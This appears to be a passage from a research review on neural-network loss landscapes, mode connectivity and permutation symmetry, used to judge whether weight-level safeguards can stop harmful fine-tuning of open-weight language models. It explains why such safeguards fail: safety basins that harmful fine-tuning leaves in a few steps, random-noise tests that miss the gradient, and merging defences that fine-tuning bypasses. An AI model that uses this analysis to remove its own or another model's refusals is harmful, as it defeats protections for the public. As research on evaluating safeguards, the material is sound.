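Later attempts to repeat these results were less successful. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025), Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues ran the chain method four times on ResNet-20 with the original code and settings. The four paths had peak training losses of 0.52, 0.54, 1.54 and 1.65. Draxler and colleagues had warned that a search can get stuck on a bad path, and had replaced such paths with detours through other trained networks before reporting their averages. Their low averages therefore show that good paths exist, but a single search may not find one.

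Tian and colleagues also question whether the networks at the ends of the 2018 curves were independent. The training script that Garipov and colleagues released uses the same random seed by default, so running it twice without changing the seed produces two closely related networks. But the published experiments used different software, and Garipov and colleagues state that their networks started from different random weights. More seriously, when Tian and colleagues applied the curve method to two independent VGG-16 networks, the loss on the curve rose above 1.15.

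Tian and colleagues' own method worked better. It moves one network towards the other in small steps, starting with the layers nearest the input. After each step, it rescales the moved layers to keep the spread of their weights constant, then trains the network briefly to bring the loss back down. They repeated the experiment at least ten times for each of three architectures, including a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models), and the training loss stayed below 0.1 on every path. They also joined networks trained with different learning rates and weight penalties. With extra tuning, they kept the loss below 0.006 on one path for ResNet-18.

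Finding these paths takes a lot of computation. A standard ResNet-18 path took 21 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip and at least 3,584 passes through the training data, whereas training each of the two networks it connects took only 30 passes. Moving all the layers at once failed on this network. The training loss stayed low along the path but the test loss rose, so a path can preserve a network's behavior on its training data without fully preserving its behavior on new data.

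### When do copies of one network stay connected?

Some pairs of networks have no barrier even on the straight line between them. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied when this happens in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order and different random changes to the images. They measured the error at 30 points on the line between the finished copies. They called the network stable at step k if the highest error was less than two percentage points above the average error of the two copies.

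| Network | Data | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | pass 28 through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | pass 18 through the data | 20% |

These figures are for test error. On the training data, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point tested.

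Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run whatever the value of k. The results did not change, so they depended on the state of the network when it was copied.

When two copies of a larger network trained from the same initial weights, the error on the line between their solutions rose to the level of random guessing. Both solutions were good, so the barrier between them didn't stop ordinary training from reaching either one. A high barrier on the line also can't settle the dispute about the 2018 curves, because even networks with the same starting weights can have one between them.

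Fine-tuning begins long after the early phase in which networks become stable. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a survey of methods for averaging models, names a shared pre-trained starting point as the most important reason why fine-tuned language models are linearly connected.

### Image generators, image-text models and language models

Nearly all of this early evidence came from image classifiers. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) extended the layer-by-layer method to a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise in stages, and to NanoCLIP, a contrastive model, which learns to give a picture and its caption similar internal representations. They trained two networks of each kind from different random seeds and looked for a path between each pair.

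They moved the layers in an order that followed each model's structure, working from the outer layers inwards in the diffusion model and alternating between the image and text parts in NanoCLIP. The training loss stayed below 0.04 for the diffusion model and at or below 0.09 for NanoCLIP. The chain method of Draxler and colleagues failed on NanoCLIP, where its path reached a loss of 6.69 and accuracy fell to 5%. The successful searches took 59 hours for the diffusion model and 77 hours for NanoCLIP, each on one graphics card.

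Success also depended on the optimizer. Yao and colleagues used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, to repair the network after each move. When they replaced it with plain stochastic gradient descent, the loss on NanoCLIP rose by up to a factor of 100. Even on the successful diffusion path, the networks in the middle generally produced worse pictures than those at the ends, despite having about the same training loss.

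In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small versions of the language model GPT-2, some with AdamW and others with Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the strength of an update across the directions of a weight matrix. The two optimizers leave visibly different patterns in the weights. For each pair of models, they first matched up the internal units, then compared the straight line between the models with a path that had one trainable bend.

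| Barrier in validation loss, range over five text datasets | Straight line | One bend |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW to AdamW | 0.34 to 0.45, and 0.26 on one dataset | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Muon to Muon | 0.32 to 0.43, and 0.18 on one dataset | 0.01 to 0.06 |

A rise of 0.4 in this loss lowers the model's typical probability for the correct next token by about a third, while a rise of 0.05 lowers it by about 5%. The models had about 30 million weights. Zhang and colleagues also joined an AdamW model to a Muon model in a test with models of about 50 million weights. The loss was 3.51 and 3.48 at the ends and no more than 3.55 at the points they report in between.

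They also prove that a barrier can block every path between two solutions. In a network with only two hidden units and specially chosen data, AdamW and Muon favour different kinds of zero-loss solution, and any continuous path from one kind to the other must reach a loss of at least ½. In wide two-layer networks, the zero-loss solutions form one connected region, so such a barrier cannot exist. This agrees with the XOR example and suggests that barriers on every path occur mostly in networks with little spare capacity.

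### A path is not a training run

Each path that a search finds gives an upper limit on the lowest possible barrier between two networks, but a failed search gives no lower limit, because another search may succeed. Showing that every path crosses a barrier requires a proof like the one for the network with two hidden units.

Finding a path also does not show that training would follow it. All the searches above use the weights of both networks. The curve and chain methods hold both ends fixed, and the layer-by-layer method moves directly towards the destination before each round of training. Fine-tuning uses only the starting weights and a dataset. In a space of 11 million weights, roughly the size of ResNet-18, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction towards any chosen point, with a cosine of typically about 0.0003.

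On a perfectly flat path, the gradient has no component along the path, so it doesn't push gradient descent towards the other end. Even where a path leads downhill, gradient descent may leave it, because it takes the steepest direction at each step. That direction may lead to a shallow minimum while a gentler slope nearby leads to a deeper one.

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which training misses a solution that exists. Tian and colleagues trained a small transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 97, using half of all pairs for training and the rest for testing. With a random split, the network first fitted the training pairs and learned to solve the test pairs only much later, a delay called grokking. When they instead put each pair (a, b) in the same half as its mirror image (b, a), accuracy on the test pairs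 stayed low in ten repetitions.

Weights that solve every sum have a low loss on both halves of the data, however it is split. Training reached such weights with the random splits, so they exist, but it did not reach them with the mirrored split. This failure is only partly analogous to a trap, because the training never used the test pairs, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model for a harmful purpose trains on harmful examples directly. The result is more relevant to whether a model that has fitted those examples can also handle new harmful requests.

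### From a bad point to a good one

Most of these studies join two networks that do the same task equally well. A trapped model and a harmful model are both good at ordinary tasks, so the results suggest that a path of low benign loss may join them. The results do not show how the harmful loss changes along that path, from high at the trapped model to low at the harmful one.

The harmful loss is already high at the released weights, so a barrier is less likely to block fine-tuning. A path out of the trap is open as long as the harmful loss never rises above that starting value, whereas a path between two good networks has to keep the loss low throughout.

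One theorem covers ends of unequal loss. Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, considers networks with one hidden layer, a limit on each hidden unit's input weights and a penalty on the output weights. Take any two settings of the weights whose loss is at most λ. Baturin proves that some path between them stays below λ plus an amount that shrinks as the network gets wider. For a network with n ≥ 2 inputs and m hidden units, this amount is at most a constant times

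m^(−1/(n − 1))

Halving the limit takes four times as many units with three inputs and 1,024 times as many with eleven, so the theorem gives little assurance for networks with many inputs. Baturin also notes that the result does not describe how gradient descent moves.

The training that leads a model into a trap often provides a path out. Suppose the developer starts from a model that has the harmful capability and trains it in many small steps until it reaches the trap. Reversing those steps leads back to the original model. If the harmful loss was never higher along the way than it is at the trap, no barrier blocks this path. The developer can then claim only that fine-tuning will miss the path or follow it slowly. This argument does not apply if the model never had the capability.

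*The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) uses the chain method to find a path from a poor local minimum to a global one in a network with 136 weights. Along the path, the loss was flat and slightly bumpy until it dropped suddenly near the global minimum. Such a path is very hard for gradient descent to follow, because along most of it the gradient gives almost no indication of the drop ahead. A network this small has little spare capacity, so its landscape may be a poor guide to that of a large language model.

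## Do permutation symmetries remove barriers or add ways out?

Some barriers between separately trained networks arise because the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Two networks can do nearly the same computation with their units in different places, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated units. Reordering one network's units to match the other's often lowers the barrier, sometimes to zero. But reordering doesn't help or hinder fine-tuning, because gradient descent works the same way whatever order the units are in.

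### Swapping two units

A network of two ReLUs can output its input x by computing relu(x) − relu(−x). The first unit has input and output weights of 1, and the second has input and output weights of −1. Swapping the two units changes all four weights but not the function. In general, reordering the hidden units of a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, a property called permutation symmetry.

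Averaging the two settings makes every weight zero, so the network halfway between them outputs zero for every input. Suppose the inputs are +1 and −1 equally often and the loss is half the squared error. Along the straight line, the loss rises from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0. The midpoint is a saddle point, because the gradient there is zero and the loss falls towards either copy but rises in some other directions. This barrier separates two copies of the same perfect solution, so the networks on either side of it have the same capabilities.

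A layer of n units has n! orderings. For 4,096 units that is about 10^13,020, and adding a second layer of the same size squares the number. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^55,109 orderings for the image classifier ResNet-50, compared with at most about 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

### The single-basin conjecture

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that if a network is wide enough, most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent belong to a set in which any two have no barrier on the straight line between them once the units of one are suitably reordered.

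There are too many orderings to check, so Entezari and colleagues compared independently trained networks with random reorderings of a single trained network. For any barrier between the reordered networks, an ordering that removes it certainly exists. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the barriers in the two groups had similar heights and changed in similar ways with width and depth. This is indirect evidence that reordering can also remove the barriers between independently trained networks, because, as Ainsworth and colleagues point out, those networks could have equally high barriers that no reordering removes.

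Entezari and colleagues also proved a version of the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. The error in their bound shrinks roughly as h^(−1/(2d + 4)), where h is the number of hidden units and d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the error takes about 17 million times as many hidden units, so the theorem offers little assurance for networks of practical size.

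### Matching the units of two networks

Ainsworth and colleagues tested the conjecture more directly by searching for good orderings. They developed three methods:

- Activation matching pairs units that respond similarly to the training data.
- Weight matching pairs units with similar weights and needs no data. Finding the best ordering for several layers at once is NP-hard, so the method improves one layer at a time until nothing changes.
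- The third method uses training to find an ordering that lowers the loss at the midpoint. It gave the best results but cost far more computation.

Weight matching took 33 seconds for ResNet-50. In a few tests on randomly reordered networks, it recovered the original order exactly after three or four passes over the layers.

All three methods removed the barrier between small networks trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, weight matching left a barrier between ResNet-20 networks of standard width but removed it between much wider ones. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. The averaged network classified 51% of images correctly, compared with 1.4% after an earlier matching method.

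The methods also failed for narrow networks, networks early in training, VGG networks on handwritten digits, and some small networks trained with unsuitable learning rates. They failed on ConvNeXt too, an image classifier whose design allows relatively few reorderings. A search can fail even when a good ordering exists, so experiments can hardly disprove the conjecture for a wide network.

Part of the remaining barrier comes from averaging. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues found that the activations of an averaged network vary too little from one input to another, even after matching. Two imperfectly matched units partly cancel when averaged, and the variation shrinks further through the layers. Rescaling the activations to restore their variation reduced the barrier by 74% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and by 90% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A high loss at the midpoint can therefore be mostly an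 effect of averaging that a simple correction removes.

Extra width does not always lower the barrier. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs that learn to imitate another such network. The barrier that remains after reordering the neurons falls, rises and then falls again as the network gets wider.

The evidence also concerns mainly pairs of networks. An ordering that aligns network A with B may not align A with C. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* finds that barriers among three networks fell as width increased, which is only early evidence that one ordering could align a network with all the others. It also finds that a single ordering can keep two networks aligned over much of their training.

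### Deliberately chosen solutions can stay apart

The conjecture covers only solutions that ordinary training is likely to find. Ainsworth and colleagues built a counterexample by hand, in which a network with two hidden layers of two units each must detect points with x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. One solution checks x₂ in the first layer and x₁ in the second, while the other checks them in the opposite order. Both classify every point correctly, but none of the four possible orderings of the units removes the barrier between them. Reordering moves units only within a layer, so it cannot move a computation from one layer to another.

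This matters for safeguards because a developer chooses a trap deliberately. The trapped weights may differ from anything ordinary training on the same tasks would produce, so the conjecture gives little reason to expect reordering neurons to connect them to a harmful model.

### Transformers have more symmetries

Reordering the units in a transformer's ordinary hidden layers leaves its output unchanged. The transformer also has attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and reordering them also leaves the output unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes a further symmetry inside each head. The head compares tokens using the product of its query and key weight matrices. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse,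 suitably transposed, leaves the product unchanged.

Reordering units and heads removes only some of the arbitrary differences between two transformers. Zhang and colleagues note that accounting for a model's symmetries often reveals straight-line connections. They cite Theus and colleagues (2025), who extend the study of connectivity to transformers.

Networks designed with fewer symmetries give more direct evidence that symmetry causes barriers. Zhao and colleagues report that when Lim and colleagues (2024) removed the permutation and scaling symmetries from networks, separately trained networks had lower barriers between them. The loss also fell more steadily along the line from the starting weights to the trained ones.

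### Saddles and valleys between the copies

In the two-unit example, a path with bends has a lower peak than the straight line:

| Change | Unit 1: input, output weight | Unit 2: input, output weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 0 |
| Turn off unit 1's output | 1, 0 | −1, −1 | ¼ |
| Reverse unit 1's input weight | −1, 0 | −1, −1 | ¼ |
| Transfer the output weight from unit 2 to unit 1 | −1, −1 | −1, 0 | ¼ |
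| Reverse unit 2's input weight | −1, −1 | 1, 0 | ¼ |
| Turn on unit 2's output | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

No path can do better, because unit 1's input weight must change sign, so at some point it is zero and the unit outputs nothing. The other unit can then handle only positive or only negative inputs, which leaves a loss of at least ¼. So a suitable reordering can remove a barrier that even curved paths cannot avoid. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a similar result for linear networks with invertible weight matrices. Some of their perfect solutions lie in separate regions, and reordering units moves a solution from one region to another.

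*Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (Brea, Simsek and colleagues, 2019) constructs such paths in larger networks. The method gradually brings the input weights of two units together while training all the other weights to keep the loss low. Once the two units are identical, they can be swapped without changing the loss, and the path then follows the same steps in reverse to reach the reordered solution. The point where the units meet has zero gradient and is usually a saddle. The network there is equivalent to one with one fewer unit, so its loss is that of the smaller network. From there, every other ordering of the layer's units can be reached without changing the loss.

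In networks trained on handwritten digits, the loss at the meeting point fell as the hidden layers widened from 10 to 25 units. Training accuracy dropped only slightly along the path.

One spare unit can remove this barrier entirely, as it does in the XOR network. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) proves the general result. If the smallest network able to reach zero loss has only one solution apart from reorderings of its units, adding one unit to each hidden layer joins all the reordered copies of that solution into one connected region of zero loss.

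Zhang and colleagues use the same idea to connect different solutions, not only copies of one solution. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, they merge units that respond to the same training examples. If the network is wide enough, merging frees at least half the units, and they can build a second solution in those units before removing the first. The required width depends on how many different sets of examples a unit can respond to, which can be enormous for realistic data.

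Symmetry creates saddles as well as connections. Şimşek and colleagues counted the flat regions containing saddles and those containing perfect solutions. The saddle regions are far more numerous when a network has only a few spare units, but the reverse is true when it has many. They also trained networks from 50 random starts to imitate a network with four hidden units. Networks with five hidden units reached a perfect solution in only some of the runs, while networks with 45 did so consistently. This result agrees with the counts, although the counts don't measure how likely training is to enter each kind of region.

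### Identical units can confine training

Permutation symmetry provides one way to confine gradient descent. If two units in a layer have identical input and output weights, their gradients are identical too, so their weights stay identical after every step. Şimşek and colleagues prove this for any differentiable loss that is unchanged when the units swap places.

They illustrate this with a loss over two weights that is zero when the weights add up to 3 and multiply to 2, so the solutions are (1, 2) and (2, 1). If the weights start equal, gradient descent keeps them equal, and with small steps it ends at a saddle near (1.44, 1.44). Random batches of data don't separate two identical units, because both receive the same gradient on every batch.

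A developer could use this effect by making many units identical, which would restrict fine-tuning to what a narrower network can learn. But the released model would also have to do its ordinary tasks with that smaller capacity. The confinement is also fragile. In the two-weight example, any small difference between the weights grows and carries gradient descent away from the saddle.

### Why reordering does not slow fine-tuning

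Let w be the weights of a model and P a reordering of its units. The reordered model computes the same function, so it has the same loss on any data:

L(Pw) = L(w)

Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives PᵀL′ = ∇L(w), where L′ is the gradient at Pw. Reversing a reordering is the same as transposing its matrix, so

∇L(Pw) = P∇L(w)

One step of gradient descent from the reordered weights therefore gives

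Pw − η∇L(Pw) = P(w − η∇L(w))

The right-hand side is the result of taking one step from the original weights and then reordering them. The same holds for every later step. If fine-tuning from w recovers a harmful capability in 500 steps, fine-tuning from Pw also recovers it in 500 steps.

The argument covers random batches if both runs use the same batches. It also covers momentum and AdamW, because their rules do not depend on a weight's position. Only rounding can make the runs differ slightly. Entezari and colleagues also treat reordering a trained network as equivalent to reordering its starting weights and repeating the training.

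Reordering can put a high barrier between the released model and the original without making the released model any more resistant to fine-tuning. If the original model was close to a harmful solution H, the reordered model is equally close to PH, which is just as harmful.

Multiplying a ReLU's input weights by a positive number c and dividing its output weights by c also leaves the function unchanged, but unlike a permutation, this rescaling changes how gradient descent moves. For example, under the toy loss ½(ab − 1)², the points (a, b) = (0.5, 0.5) and (5, 0.05) both give ab = 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step from the first point raises ab to 0.29, while one step from the second raises it to 2.13, overshooting the target of 1.

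When a linear change of the weights preserves the loss, gradient descent generally behaves equivalently afterward only if the change also preserves distances. Reordering preserves distances but rescaling doesn't, so some safeguards use rescaling to raise the curvature. Rescaling still creates no barrier because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, a continuous symmetry connects the copies it produces by a path of constant loss. In the toy example, that path is the curve ab = 0.25.

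### Defences against merging

Several groups have used weight changes of this kind to stop people from merging models without permission. Merging combines fine-tuned models by averaging or adding their weights, with no further training. Song and Zheng explain that merging works well partly because models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model keep their units in the same order.

*Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) proposes a defence that breaks this alignment. It reorders the hidden units to move the weights as far as possible from those of the pre-trained model, and it randomly rescales parts of the attention heads. The protected model still computes the same function, but averaging its weights with another model's mixes unrelated units. Fine-tuning involves no such averaging, so the reordering does not affect it. The rescaling may change how fast training proceeds, but a failed merge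 is not evidence that it does.

*Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) first fine-tunes the model to spread important information more evenly over the weights, then alters some weights so that the model still does its own task but merges badly. This changes the model's function slightly, so it is not an exact symmetry and the relabelling argument does not apply. Still, the defence targets the weights halfway between two models, and fine-tuning need not pass through them.

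Some of these defences are weak even against merging. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that defences based on linear changes of the weights can be bypassed, in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*.

### Do more copies make a harmful solution easier to reach?

Reordering a harmful model's hidden units produces an equally harmful model, so a claim that no downhill path leads to the capability must cover all the reordered copies. A developer who measures the barrier between their model and a harmful one should at least match the two models' units first.

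But the number of copies is a poor guide to how easily fine-tuning can reach one, since most are far away. A random reordering leaves only one unit in its original place on average, however many units there are. Consider a layer of 4,096 units whose weight vectors have equal length and are unrelated to one another. Suppose fine-tuning has to move the layer's weights by 1% of their total length to reach a harmful solution. A typical copy is then about 140 times as far away. The closest copies differ from the harmful solution by a single swap of two units. There are about 8.4 million of them, but even they are about 3% away, roughly three times as far as the original solution.

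The copies also don't fill the space between them. If the layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it has about 34 million weights. In that many dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by 1% leaves only about 10^−146,000 of its volume. Even 10^13,020 of the smaller balls would cover almost none of the original. Real basins are not balls, but the calculation shows why a huge number of solutions does not mean one is nearby.

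The copies do not improve an attacker's odds from a random start either, because every trap is copied along with the harmful solution, and each copy of the trap is in the same position relative to its copy of the solution.

A distant copy is also hard to find by following the slope. Ainsworth and colleagues tried using the gradient at one network to choose which copy of another to move towards, expecting the direction of steepest descent to lead into a shared basin. The loss fell at first, but high barriers lay further along the path to the chosen copy.

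## Does fine-tuning stay in its basin, and is the harmful solution inside it?

Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights usually end in the same basin, and adding a little random noise to every weight of a large language model leaves most of its test scores intact. Neither fact protects a model from harmful fine-tuning, because training moves the weights in specific directions rather than random ones. In one language model, random noise that left most abilities intact moved the weights about 3,500 times as far as harmful fine-tuning did.

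### Fine-tuned copies usually share a basin

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, took an image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays. For each task, they compared two fine-tuned networks with each other, then two networks trained from random weights. They generally found no barrier on the straight line between the fine-tuned networks, and some points on that line performed slightly better than either network. There was a clear barrier between the networks trained from random weights, even when both had started from the same random weights.

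The fine-tuned networks were also closer together. On photographs they were 193 apart in weight space, compared with 815 for the other pair. If the barrier grows with the squared distance and the curvature is the same, the shorter distance alone would make the fine-tuned pair's barrier about 18 times lower. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because on chest X-rays the distances were 200 and 255, and only the other pair had a barrier.

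Neyshabur and colleagues define a basin strictly as a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, where the loss is nearly constant inside and clearly higher just beyond the edge. In the basin they found for photographs, the error rate averaged 21.1% and typically varied by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

This basin belongs to the landscape of the new task. A network trained on ImageNet cannot diagnose chest X-rays, so it starts with a high loss and fine-tuning moves it into the basin. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that fine-tuning is stuck where it starts. Pre-training sped up learning even when Neyshabur and colleagues cut the new images into blocks and shuffled the blocks, which made most of the learned visual features useless.

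In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how much pre-training stabilises the choice of basin. They copied a network, slightly changed the weights of one copy, trained both copies on exactly the same batches, and measured the barrier between the two trained networks. When training started from random weights, changing a single weight at the start was enough to create a barrier, and reordering the units did not remove it.

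After full pre-training on CIFAR-100, the barrier almost disappeared in the same test. Kwok and colleagues changed one copy's weights by up to 1% of their size at initialization and fine-tuned both copies on CIFAR-10. The barrier in training loss was 0.00, and it was at most 0.01 with the two datasets swapped. The copies stayed in one basin but moved to different points in it, ending about 39 units apart after the smallest change and 40 after one a thousand times larger.

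Results for language models were less regular. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on two tasks that test whether one sentence answers or implies another, the largest barriers came from the checkpoint with the most pre-training. More pre-training could also reduce stability in OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. Earlier work had found that fine-tuned text classifiers can form separate clusters.

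### Flat floors under random noise

A safeguard depends more on how far the weights can move before the model stops refusing harmful requests. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this distance in four open-weight chat models with seven or eight billion weights each. They chose a random direction, scaled it in each layer to match the norm of that layer's weights, and moved the weights a fraction α along it. At each position they gave the model 80 harmful requests and recorded the attack success rate, which is the percentage of responses that contained no refusal phrase.

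Close to the released weights the rate stayed low, and further out it jumped almost like a step. Peng and colleagues named the safe region the safety basin. They found one in all four models, and larger models had wider ones. They summarise its size in a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of 100 − S(α), for α between −0.5 and 0.5

Here S(α) is the attack success rate at position α. If every position counts, a model that refuses everything for α between −0.3 and 0.3 and nothing outside that range would score 60. The published formula adds the condition that S(α) is below 100. Read literally, this excludes positions where the model refuses nothing, so a narrow basin with a sharp edge would score as high as a wide one.

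The four unmodified models all had attack success rates between 0.2% and 2.5%, but their VISAGE scores differed more clearly. Peng and colleagues report that models with higher scores were safer after fine-tuning, and that a fine-tuned model keeps refusing as long as it stays within the safety basin. The second claim is nearly true by definition, because the basin is the region where the model refuses.

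Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, extended the measurements to other abilities. They added an independent random number to every weight, with the noise scale being the standard deviation of these numbers, and used tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety that mark each answer as right or wrong. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the safety score did not change up to a noise scale of 0.001, and the mathematics and general knowledge scores did not change up to 0.0015. The coding score fell from 88% without noise to 80% at 0.003 and zero by 0.006. The basin of the smallest model in the same family, with half a billion weights, had hardly any flat floor, while that of the 32-billion-weight model was almost twice as wide as that of Qwen2.5-7B.

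Chen and colleagues sampled many random directions to calculate a lower limit on the share that are flat. With 99% confidence, more than 90% of directions left the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01, and at least 65% did at 0.02. These scales are hard to reconcile with the raw scores, in which coding had already collapsed at 0.006. The test is therefore better evidence that flat directions are common than of how far the basin floor extends.

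The edge of such a basin is also a poor guide to where the nearest harmful model is. Enough random noise destroys refusals, but it also destroys the abilities an attacker wants to keep.

### Cliffs in chosen directions

Chen and colleagues also looked for the worst direction, using gradients to find the change of a given length that did the most damage. Every ability they tested had collapsed at the smallest step they plotted, in all three models. The directions in which fine-tuning moved Qwen2.5-7B were between the two extremes:

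- Towards an official version of the model for very long texts, the safety score behaved much as it did in random directions.
- Towards a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, the basins were narrower and had sharper edges.
- Towards a model fine-tuned for ten steps on harmful requests with compliant answers, the safety score collapsed quickly, but mathematics, coding and general knowledge remained intact.

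An attacker wants the last case, in which the weights leave the safety basin but stay inside the basins of the other abilities, so they meet no barrier in benign loss. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with a dataset from Betley and colleagues, who had shown that training a model to write insecure code can make it give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. The safety basin was much narrower in the direction of the gradient from insecure code than in the direction of the gradient from secure code. The general-knowledge basin was about equally wide in both directions.

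In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the direction in which harmful fine-tuning moves a model's weights with the alignment direction, which runs from the weights before safety training to the weights afterwards. The model stayed safe over a much longer range along the alignment direction than along the harmful one, so they call the safe region a "narrow safety basin". In Llama-2-7B, the two directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0006.

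Yang and colleagues conclude that movement at right angles to the alignment direction is the main source of harm. The small cosine between the fine-tuning update and the alignment direction is weak evidence for this, because unrelated directions in weight space nearly always have a small cosine. But it does show that harmful fine-tuning did not simply reverse safety training, so a safeguard that blocked only the path back to the original model would not have blocked the path that fine-tuning took.

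Their remedy adds a term to the fine-tuning loss that penalizes movement away from the alignment direction. In tests where up to 20% of the training data was harmful, it reduced the average share of unsafe responses from 21.5% to 4.1%. This could help a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers, but it doesn't protect released weights, because an attacker would leave the penalty out.

### Why a random test misses the gradient

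For a small step of length r, the change in the loss is approximately

r × (length of the gradient) × cos φ

where φ is the angle between the step and the gradient. A gradient step follows the line of the gradient, so the cosine has size 1. In a space of seven billion dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 0.000012. A gradient step therefore changes the loss about 84,000 times as much as a typical random step of the same length.

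Testing more random directions hardly helps. Of 100,000 directions, the one closest to the gradient would typically have a cosine of only about 0.00005 with it. A developer could find that all of them are flat and still know almost nothing about the direction fine-tuning will take on its first step.

Chen and colleagues accept that such directions exist. They say a pre-trained model is probably not at a true local minimum, and that the curvature of language models appears to be negative in some directions. So although the basin floor looks flat in their plots, the loss could still fall steeply in some direction from the same weights.

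### The floor of the safety basin is a slope for training

Fine-tuning can cross the edge of a safety basin without the harmful loss ever rising. A model that refuses has a high harmful loss, and the loss falls as the model becomes more willing to comply. The edge looks like a wall that fine-tuning has to climb in plots of safety basins because they show the attack success rate as height, while an attacker's fine-tuning minimizes the harmful loss.

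The floor is flat because the score counts only whether each answer passes or fails. When Chen and colleagues instead measured the likelihood that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the answers, they found a smooth and continuous landscape. They think this difference also explains why Peng and colleagues, who used likelihoods, saw ordinary capabilities decline gradually.

A score can be flat where the loss is steep, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a model either complies or refuses, and always gives the more probable response. Let z measure its preference for complying, so that the probability of complying is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The harmful loss is −ln p, and its slope with respect to z is −(1 − p).

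| Preference z | Probability of complying | Response | Harmful loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.2% | refuses | 6.00 | −1.00 |
| −4 | 1.8% | refuses | 4.02 | −0.98 |
| −2 | 11.9% | refuses | 2.13 | −0.88 |
| 2 | 88.1% | complies | 0.13 | −0.12 |

In the first three rows, the safety score stays perfect while the harmful loss falls by almost four. The loss is steepest where the model refuses most firmly. Fine-tuning follows this slope, so a constant safety score doesn't show that the loss is flat. To show that fine-tuning has no slope to follow, a developer would have to measure the gradient of the harmful loss.

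Chen and colleagues argue that pass-or-fail scoring isn't the only reason for the floor. They added noise to Qwen2.5-7B and gave each noisy version the same request for help with hacking a government database. The wording of the answers varied, but every version refused. The floor thus contains models that differ in detail but produce the same outcome. This stability is useful against accidental changes, but it does not affect the argument about the slope.

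### How far away is the harmful solution?

Ordinary safety training usually doesn't erase what a model learned in pre-training, so harmful fine-tuning needs to add little. It only has to change whether the model refuses or answers, and the weights that produce the answer can stay almost the same.

Qwen2.5-7B fits this account. In Chen and colleagues' ten-step experiment, the model quickly learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is". They also cite Qi and colleagues, who raised GPT-3.5's share of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8% by training it on ten harmful examples for five passes.

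Chen and colleagues measured how far several kinds of training had moved the weights. Most of their figures are distances from Qwen2.5-7B in its chat version:

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful data | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Difference from the base model, before chat and safety training | 26 |
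| Difference from the official version for long texts | 152 |
| Random noise at a scale of 0.003, their estimate of the basin's radius | 251 |
| Difference from the version specialised in mathematics | 1,821 |

By this measure, the harmful solution is far inside the basin, and so is the base model, at about a tenth of the radius. Both distances are compatible with a flat floor, because noise with a total length of 251 moves the weights only about 0.003 along any direction chosen in advance. Harmful fine-tuning moved them 24 times as far along its own direction. Random noise would need a length of nearly 6,000 to move them that far in that direction, and the model stops working at much shorter lengths.

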